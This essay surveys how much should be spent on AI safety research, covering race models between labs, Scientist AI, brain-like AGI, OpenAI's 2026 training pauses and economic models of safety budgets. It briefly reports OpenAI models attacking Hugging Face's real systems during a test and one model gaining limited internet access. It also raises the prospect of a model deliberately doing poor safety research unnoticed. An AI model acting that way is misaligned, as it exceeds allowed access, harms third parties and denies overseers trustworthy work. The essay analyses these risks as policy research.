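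World models have activations like any other neural network, so a probe could work. Labelled examples would be harder to produce, because a researcher can write many lies for a language model to read but can't easily do the same with video. But before a system such as V-JEPA 2 acts, an overseer could in principle check the outcomes it predicts, which isn't possible with most chatbots.

Brain-like systems would probably keep learning after release, unlike today's language models, so a probe or safety test from March could be misleading by June. Safety researchers would need to test continuously, and today's practice of evaluating a model mainly before release would give much less assurance.

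In the past, methods based on behaviour seem to have transferred best. Training with human feedback moved from simulated robots to chatbots with few changes in principle, because people can compare two backflips or two essays. Attacks on image classifiers led to attacks on language models. Interpretability also moved from images to text, but researchers had to develop many new tools. These transfers were all between kinds of neural network, so they are weaker evidence about a more radical change in how AI is built.

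### The case for studying current systems

Language models are an obvious subject for safety research because they already exist, so researchers can quickly test whether an idea about them is wrong. A theory about an unknown system may go untested for years. More than a billion people already use AI, so better safeguards also prevent harm now, whatever kind of AI is developed next.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind also argues for methods that developers could put into use at any time, in case dangerous systems arrive soon. If they do, they will most likely come from language models, because that approach attracts the most money and experts, is progressing fastest, and gives investors less reason to fund alternatives as it succeeds. If progress with language models stalls, much of the safety work will lose its value, but the danger will also recede. DeepMind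 acknowledges that the bad case is a new approach replacing the current one.

DeepMind's plan may still help in that case. The company hopes that aligned AI systems will do much of the work of aligning their successors, and these systems could presumably study a new kind of AI as well. But the plan requires models that really try to help. A model that developers have merely prevented from doing serious harm might deliberately do poor safety research, and people might not notice. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, thinks using untrusted AI to design the next generation is the most dangerous bet companies are making.

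The next approach may also have a lot in common with the current one. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, even if it isn't a language model. He estimates how soon another advance as large as the transformer might come by using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that says the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue:

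chance of waiting longer than t years = T / (T + t)

Here T is the time since the last such advance. Alexander sets T at nine years, so the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, and the chance that the next advance comes sooner is 25%. The rule is very crude, and he treats it as an upper limit on the wait because there are now many more researchers, including AI systems. Alexander is arguing that a new approach wouldn't delay AGI by much, but his estimate also weakens the case for waiting. If a new approach could arrive in three years, safety researchers may not have time to start from nothing when it does.

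### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes bases his case for preparing early on the human brain. People can found companies and invent sciences without anyone redesigning their brains for each task, and the instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome. He infers that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models don't have it. He expects that once researchers find it, training a human-level system from scratch will take about one gaming graphics card. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less.

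If he is right, much current safety work would be aimed at the wrong target. Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so agreements with a few large companies would achieve little, and people might not have long to test weaker versions. Byrnes also worries that researchers who want to replace language models describe their work as more controllable or robust, and so attract support from people worried about AI. *Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from AGI agents, makes the related but milder argument that expectations about AGI's safety should draw much more on what is known about animal and human intelligence.

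One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that some simple ideas take a long time to find, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved despite a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had waited since 1859 for a proof, which supports his point. But AI helped prove it in November 2026, which strengthens another objection, that language models will discover the new method themselves. Byrnes answers that he would still want to know what happens after the discovery.

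The best reply seems to come from a commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Foom and Doom 1*. The first version of a new method will probably be inefficient, and people may combine it with language models before it works well alone. It would then take time and a lot of computing power to improve, so safety researchers would have something to study. Byrnes also doesn't argue in the essay for his central premise, that language models will never reach superintelligence, and their progress since 2025 has made it less plausible. Still, his argument can justify more than one researcher even if it is unlikely to be right.

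### Scientist AI and formal guarantees

Bengio's proposal, called Scientist AI, is to change the goal of training so that safety doesn't have to be added later. His non-profit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). He thinks current models pick up hidden goals in two ways: by imitating people, who have goals of their own, and by learning to win approval. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that would instead estimate how likely statements are to be true:

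1. Software rewrites each source to separate what someone claimed from what is true. A web page saying the Moon is hollow becomes "this page claimed, on this date, that the Moon is hollow".
2. The predictor learns to give the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would give after seeing all this evidence.
3. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after someone uses its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning that would teach it to prefer some futures to others.
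4. Before the system gives an answer, the predictor estimates how much more likely harm would be than if the system said nothing. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

The fourth step measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system stays silent and 2% if it answers. The log-odds are −4.60 and −3.89, so answering adds about 0.7. With a limit of 0.5, the system would withhold the answer.

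Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, mainly because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. As a simplified example, suppose a disaster required the predictor to understate the danger on 20 separate questions, and it had an independent 10% chance of doing so on each. The chance of all 20 errors would be 0.1^20, or one in 100 billion billion. Real errors might not be independent, so the argument depends on training not pushing the predictor towards the errors that would cause harm.

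The proof doesn't cover misuse of the predictor or honest mistakes that happen to be disastrous. It also assumes the first step works, and the paper lists requirements for that step without giving a complete method. A blog critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that the approach would have the same alignment failures as agents.

Another difficulty is that customers mostly want agents. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said one could build an agent by asking the predictor which action would probably achieve the user's goal safely, and that similar guarantees would apply. However, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the July safety case doesn't by itself cover agents built on the predictor. The predictor could be used sooner to check the actions of other companies' agents.

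Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than ordinary models. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would then already be investing in it. Bengio answered that they are too busy competing to consider a different approach, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. Critics also think Scientist AI may arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, roughly what OpenAI was expected to spend on compute every six hours in 2026, and a frontier-scale version would cost billions. But Scientist AI could reuse most of the techniques and data behind current models, so it should take less time to develop than brain-like AGI, and LawZero can test parts of it at small scale.

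Yudkowsky and Soares want a more complete break. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the current approach a dead end for alignment. They think people could build a safe superintelligence with a much better understanding and different formal tools, though they don't want to go back to symbolic AI. However, their own institute spent about a decade looking for such tools and then turned to advocacy. AI systems that write checkable proofs may make this research much faster. But a proof can only show that a system meets a specification, and nobody knows how to specify "does no serious harm" for a system that acts in the world.

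In McAleese's count, agent foundations, brain-like AGI, LawZero and the British programme on mathematical guarantees together have about 20 full-time equivalents, or 3% of the technical field. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the British programme pays for research at other organisations. Early work on an unknown system is likely to be less productive than work on an existing one, so the share of effort these areas get should be smaller than the chance that language models fall short. But the second person to study brain-like AGI would probably add more than the 123rd to study interpretability.

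## Why companies spend more on capability than on safety

The simplest explanation is that a company keeps most of what it earns from a more capable model but gets only a small part of what the world gains from a safer one. Competition makes this worse, because spending time and chips on safety can let a rival get ahead. But companies also have selfish reasons to pay for safety, and some of those became much stronger in 2026.

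### A worldwide risk on one company's budget

Economists call a lower risk of global catastrophe a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion, and an AI catastrophe would destroy it and cost the world $100 trillion, including the company's value. For $5 billion, the company could run a safety project that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On average the world would gain $100 billion, twenty times the project's cost. But the company's own expected gain would be only $2 billion, so it would lose $3 billion. If it could instead spend the $5 billion on a better model and earn $8 billion from customers, even a careful, well-informed company would have a strong financial reason to choose the model.

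If one company publishes a good safety method, its rivals can use it for free, so each company has some reason to wait for another to do the work.

This argument explains less than it seems to, because 2% of an enormous benefit can still be a lot of money. Anthropic's computing for safety cost very roughly $360 million in the first half of 2026. At a valuation of $2 trillion, that would pay for itself by lowering the chance of the company's destruction by 0.018 percentage points. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave extremely bad long-run outcomes a 5% chance, so a purely selfish company that took that risk seriously might spend much more. Either companies doubt that more money would reduce the risk much, or something else is holding their spending down.

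### The race model

Competition is the most obvious possible explanation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of its effect. In the model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if a team wins with a safety level of 0.4, there is a 60% chance of disaster.

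A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.1, both know this, and e is 1. If A chose complete safety, it would score 0.5, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.6. A would have to cut its safety to prevent this, and B could then cut its own further, until B had no precautions left. B would then score 1.1, and A would stay ahead by lowering its safety to 0.4. A would win, as it would have if both teams had been completely safe, but the chance of disaster would now be 60%.

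If e is 0.5 instead, A can choose a safety level of 0.8. To overtake A, B would have to lower its own safety level to 0.4, which would give it an expected value of 0.4. Letting A win also gives B 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so B has no reason to try to overtake. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

For the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

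| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility and extra teams each raise the risk or leave it the same. More surprisingly, knowledge of teams' capabilities raises it too. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), up to 1, where n is the number of teams. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, and five choose 0.4. A team that can see a rival close behind has a much clearer reason to cut corners.

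Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The teams would be better off if they could agree not to race. Under a payoff formula from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), two fully informed teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 each have an expected payoff of 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe.

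### What today's companies do differently

In the model, teams compete in a single race, but real companies release new AI models every few months, and a company in second place can still earn billions. The teams in the model also can't make agreements about their safety levels, but in September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint safety standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, whereas some real ones improve the product. These differences suggest that the model is too pessimistic. But it is too optimistic about disasters, because only the winner can cause one, and in reality a company in third place could too.

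*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capabilities at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress favours restraint but can't rule out a race.

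In this model, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, restraint is easier to sustain when firms know about each other's progress, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in this model can also react to each other, which seems closer to how AI companies behave.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the public-good problem from the contest for first place. In the main scenario, three companies each count only a third of the danger their speed adds, and arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. They complete the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best rule common to all three would lengthen that stage to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%.

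The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after companies start counting all the danger their research adds, because the two problems multiply each other. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that the common rule would remove. If companies count all the danger first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by only 27 points. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the 69 points.

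These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. He therefore attributes to the contest whatever part of that speed the other forces can't explain.

The newer models are also more informative about speed than about safety budgets. Fudenberg and Koh fix the rate of safety progress, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and Gan fixes safety at 5% of compute. Gan calculates that if every company had to raise that to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would offset some of the gain by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. That leaves no compute for customers, who have no value in the model, so real companies would probably offset less.

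*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little experimental evidence. People played a two-player race in which unsafe moves were faster and paid more, but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Falling behind led players to take more risks. But a laboratory game is weak evidence about a company with a board and lawyers. And OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 even though it was behind Anthropic in revenue.

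### When safety pays

Businesses won't give an AI agent access to their email and bank accounts if it might delete or leak data, so AI companies can charge more for a reliable model. Training with human feedback was profitable for a similar reason. But customers are paying for a model that works now, and have much less reason to pay for research on whether its successor in three years will deceive its developers.

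Customers can also punish carelessness if they find out about it. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), companies share the market in proportion to their speed, and a company caught ignoring safety earns nothing. If ignoring safety doubles a company's speed, it gets two thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, ignoring safety then earns more on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%, because 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2. This incentive to be careful is probably strong for products that millions of people use and weak for what happens inside a laboratory before release.

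Regulators add some pressure to spend on safety. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. These will cost money, but Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. OpenAI has also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Curi's sources say companies now expect some regulation and are trying to shape it.

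Employees may have more influence than customers, because the best researchers are scarce. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep these researchers. Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI says that its policy positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. Its tolerance also has limits, and it has fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

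Amodei describes how recruitment can spread good practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it probably works best for practices that candidates can see. A candidate can easily check whether a company publishes its safety research, but not how many chips its safety team gets.

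### What the employees' petition asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 people have signed. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

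An early copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories make up about 27% of Anthropic's staff and 8% of OpenAI's, based on approximate staff numbers from February. The true shares are lower because both companies have been hiring since then.

The signatories include company leaders as well as employees, among them people who work on pretraining, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Amodei. Amodei could increase Anthropic's safety budget without a petition, but he can't make OpenAI or Google slow down. The petition is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure described in the race models, though blaming competition is also convenient for them. Mark Zuckerberg opposed the petition, and some critics suspected leading companies of wanting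 to change the rules in their own favour, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

The statement doesn't mention safety budgets, so people could sign it whether they think safety teams already have enough chips or need ten times as many.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had required safeguards during the development of models at that level, so a rule adopted before these events did have some effect.

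On August 18 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed down to strengthen its safeguards. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company has used since.

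OpenAI's August pause came at a bad time for its business. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, which disappointed investors because Anthropic's was over $11.5 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause. So a company will sometimes slow down even when its main rival doesn't, at least for a few weeks after a serious incident. Sam Altman also discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. Some outsiders wondered whether a "safety pause" could hide a disappointing training run, but they had no way to check.

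The pauses are much weaker evidence about budgets. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI "shifted resources towards safety", but stopping a training run doesn't by itself give safety researchers more resources. The company can use the freed chips to serve customers or run other capability experiments, and in September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

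Monitoring is the clearest example of safety requiring extra resources. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to generate their output. The share of the company's total compute is smaller. For example, if the monitored work used 30% of R&D compute, monitoring would add an amount equal to 6% of R&D compute.

Even so, OpenAI found this compute within weeks, whereas its Superalignment team reportedly never got close to the fifth it was promised. This fits the public-good argument quite well. When OpenAI's model breaks into another company's systems, OpenAI suffers much of the damage, but research on controlling superhuman AI mostly benefits other people. The danger was also much more obvious in 2026 than in 2023, which may explain some of the difference.

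### The case for safety research at the frontier

Companies argue that they can't do good safety research without building frontier models and earning the money to pay for them. Some dangers do appear only in capable systems, and nobody could have studied July's attack on Hugging Face in a model too weak to carry it out. Revenue also pays for safety work, and Anthropic alone may already spend more on it than all the large philanthropic funders did in 2025. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

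Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why that is a serious problem. They use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which developers are safe as long as their systems' capabilities stay within the range they know how to handle. Racing leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability and encourages companies to move people and AI labour from safety to capability. For example, 100 safety researchers can do 100 person-years of work on a generation of models that lasts a year, but only 50 if the next generation arrives after six months. Doubling the team would make up the lost person-years, but it wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes four months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on safety harder. It focuses mainly on a race between the US and China, but companies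 have similar reasons to keep secrets.

Safety researchers may need access to frontier models, but they don't necessarily have to work for the companies that build them. Outside evaluators can study a model inside a company, and the best downloadable models are only about three months behind the frontier. Working at such a company matters most for research that changes how a frontier model is trained, and for finding problems before release.

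The argument from revenue is harder to judge. If safety gets 6% of R&D compute, every dollar spent on computing for safety comes with almost $16 spent on computing for other research. This is worthwhile if rivals would have done nearly all of that other research anyway. Some of Anthropic's customers and investors would certainly have gone to OpenAI or Google instead. But a strong competitor also makes the others move faster. In Gan's main scenario, going from two companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so a third company's safety research would have to be extremely valuable to make up for its effect on the race.

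## How much should go to safety research

Competition gives AI companies reasons to spend less on safety than would be best for the world, but that doesn't show how much would be best. Published answers differ widely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is only about 1%, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, or about $1.9 trillion in the US alone. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets. A third of what OpenAI and Anthropic may spend on R&D compute in 2026 would be about $18 billion. Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also favoured more safety research, without naming a figure.

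### Average and marginal value

The average value of safety research is what it achieves in total divided by its total cost. Its marginal value is what the next dollar would achieve, which is what matters when deciding whether to spend more. Airlines spend far less on smoke detectors than on fuel, and the detectors are worth much more than they cost. But once every cabin and cargo hold has enough of them, another one does almost nothing.

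A low safety share therefore doesn't prove that safety needs more money. Six percent of a company's R&D compute could be too little for safety, or it could be plenty if the researchers have run out of good experiments. A low share is still some evidence for more funding, because a problem few people have worked on probably has some easy discoveries left. Bengio and colleagues don't know whether technical work can solve the main safety problems in time, but they think more of it may help because comparatively little has been done.

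Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", since actual spending is close to zero percent of the world economy. But their 10% is the value of removing the danger completely, and a budget has to depend on how much the spending would reduce the risk. A cure for a disease might be worth a great deal, but it could still be a mistake to spend that much looking for one if the research had little chance of success.

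### From the value of a life to a budget

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes this effect. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. This "value of a statistical life" comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% chance of death from AI is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it is $5,000 to $10,000 a year,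 but spending that much is justified only if it removes the whole risk.

To allow for spending that removes only some of it, Jones derives a condition for the best level:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for the average American. When the condition holds, the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar spent on everything else. Jones guesses that the elasticity is at least 0.01 and assumes the risk is 1%, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

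The full model has a formula for how risk falls with spending:

risk left = R × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − q)^(s × T)]

R is the risk with no spending, f is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. q is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, R is 1%, f and q are both one half, T is ten years, and future generations are given no weight. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

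| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the fraction that money can remove, because only their product matters. The last two rows are both below the baseline because spending isn't worth much sacrifice if it does very little, and people don't need to spend as much if it does a lot. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

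### Counting the whole cost

These percentages are probably much too high. The March 2025 version of the model includes the effect of ten years of spending but seems to include the cost of only one. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP for ten years would remove two thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40% of a year's GDP, but it would cost 158%, about four times as much.

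If the model includes the cost of all ten years of spending, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents in the baseline, and the best budget is zero. With the same change, the 1.8% in the short calculation becomes the total for the decade as a share of one year's GDP. That is 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion in the US.

The zero doesn't mean that safety research is a waste of money. It follows from the baseline's very pessimistic assumption that halving the removable risk would take a whole year of American GDP, about $29 trillion. The table below keeps the rest of the baseline, charges for all ten years, and varies the cost of each halving:

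| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best yearly spending if risk is 0.5% | If risk is 1% | If risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion |
| $100 billion | $59 billion | $69 billion | $79 billion |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $360 billion | $450 billion |
| $29 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best budget depends much more on how effective the spending is than on the size of the risk. Doubling the risk justifies paying for only one more halving of it. Making each halving ten times as expensive raises the best budget about five- to sevenfold, until halvings become too expensive to be worth buying. With a risk of 1%, that happens when each halving costs about $12 trillion.

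People argue much more about the probability of doom than about how much a billion dollars of safety research would lower it, though the second question has more influence on the budget. Nobody has a good estimate of that effect, but in the model, more spending is justified across a very wide range of estimates. Safety spending in 2026 may be about $5 billion, including the companies' own computing for safety. With a 1% risk, that would be about right if halving the risk cost around $4 billion, too much if it cost over $12 trillion, and too little anywhere in between, even counting only American lives. The main doubt is whether each halving would cost the same as the one before, since the easiest work usually comes first.

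### Dividing a company's chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where a company should find the compute for more safety research, which can't be worked out from a budget for a whole economy. It models a single company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The model covers the 18 months from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. A regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

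Danger builds up in two ways, with each month that a powerful system exists and with each increase in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. The speed of learning depends on safety's share of compute:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the learning, such as what a company finds out by studying models already in use, needs no compute of its own. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% makes learning overall only about a fifth faster.

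At the starting shares, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share to 14.8% throughout, the chance falls to 58%. It falls to 51% with better timing, where the company puts more than a third of its compute into safety research at the start and cuts that to 5% by the halfway point. What researchers learn early protects against almost all of the danger. The company also has fewer chips and weaker models early on, so customers lose less. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

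All these results follow from assumed inputs, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75% is the same AI Futures Project figure that Gan used to model racing companies. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%, which is also based on that group's example. The model can't be evidence that safety research works, because Gan assumed it does.

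It is more useful for comparing choices. For example, it shows how quickly marginal value can fall. Taking 11.5% of customers' services lowers the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points. Taking another 23% lowers it by 15 more, and taking a further 35% lowers it by only 6.

Customers aren't always the best source of the extra chips. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays the day when the company finishes its research and can use those chips to serve customers. If all the research chips could serve customers immediately, the company loses a lot from the delay, and the extra chips should come from customers. If none could, some should come from capability research as well. Some should also come from capability research if it uses more than about 64% of compute, because taking a few chips from a large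 share causes less delay. Anthropic may be in that position, since paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the other 73% includes free users, so its research share could be below 64%.

### Floors and caps

Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. They argue that larger models won't automatically solve the open safety problems, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend more, but not to choose a third over a quarter or a half. The figure is better understood as a demand for safety funding comparable to capabilities funding. To reach a third, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its R&D compute more than fivefold. The increase would be somewhat smaller under Bengio and colleagues'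 definition of safety, which also includes work on bias and defences against AI-enabled attacks.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes legal minimums instead. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators could raise it once they saw that it was producing real safety research.

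In November, Dean and Larsen of the same group proposed capping capability work at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to agree on something longer-lasting.

A cap on capability research doesn't guarantee much more compute for safety. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, capability R&D falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while other R&D rises only from 4% to 11%. Safety researchers would mainly gain time, which could be more useful than chips for slow experiments.

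It is less clear when a slowdown helps most. The AI Futures Project sees a weakness in fixed percentages because they gain most of their time while AI is still fairly weak. It would rather gain time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research. In Gan's model, by contrast, it is best to cut capability research at the start, because this gives safety knowledge more time to build up before every later step. Much of the disagreement comes from Gan's baseline assumption that a month of safety research is equally productive whether AI is weak or strong. Gan calculates that shifting safety compute later relative to customers' use could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. Such an increase seems quite possible if AI systems come to do most of the research.

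### Whether the field can use more money

A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can use well before it runs short of people, projects or managers. A 2026 post from the blog The Counterfactual argues that safety research couldn't absorb the billions that may soon come from AI fortunes, since only a few thousand people work on AI risk. Only about 30 to 60 people in the field decide on grants, and three of them handled the $140 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away last year.

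This is a serious objection to multiplying the budget tenfold next year, but a weaker one to growing it quickly. The post quotes Julian Hazell, who makes grants at Coefficient, as saying that the team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, with about the same impact per dollar. Hazell was judging the team's own work, but if this is right, the team had lacked people to assess projects more than it had lacked good projects. The Counterfactual suggests training more grantmakers, building computing clusters for safety research and offering large prizes. It also suggests hiring senior researchers away from capability work, where most of them earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. Hiring 500 of them, at $1 million each in pay and another $1 million each in computing, would cost $1 billion a year and nearly double Stephen McAleese's count of technical safety staff.

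Limited capacity also matters less if funding grows steadily. A budget of $2 billion that rises by 50% a year exceeds $15 billion after five years. Because capacity takes time to build, its current limits are partly a reason to start early, especially if the research might be needed within a few years. Companies have more room to expand immediately, since they already have experienced researchers and can move chips between projects in weeks.

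### When safety research speeds up capability

Spending more on safety could also make AI more capable, which would undo some of the benefit. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate them, because companies know much more about their research than a regulator does. It proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from research done with the compute they set aside for safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would then fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors.

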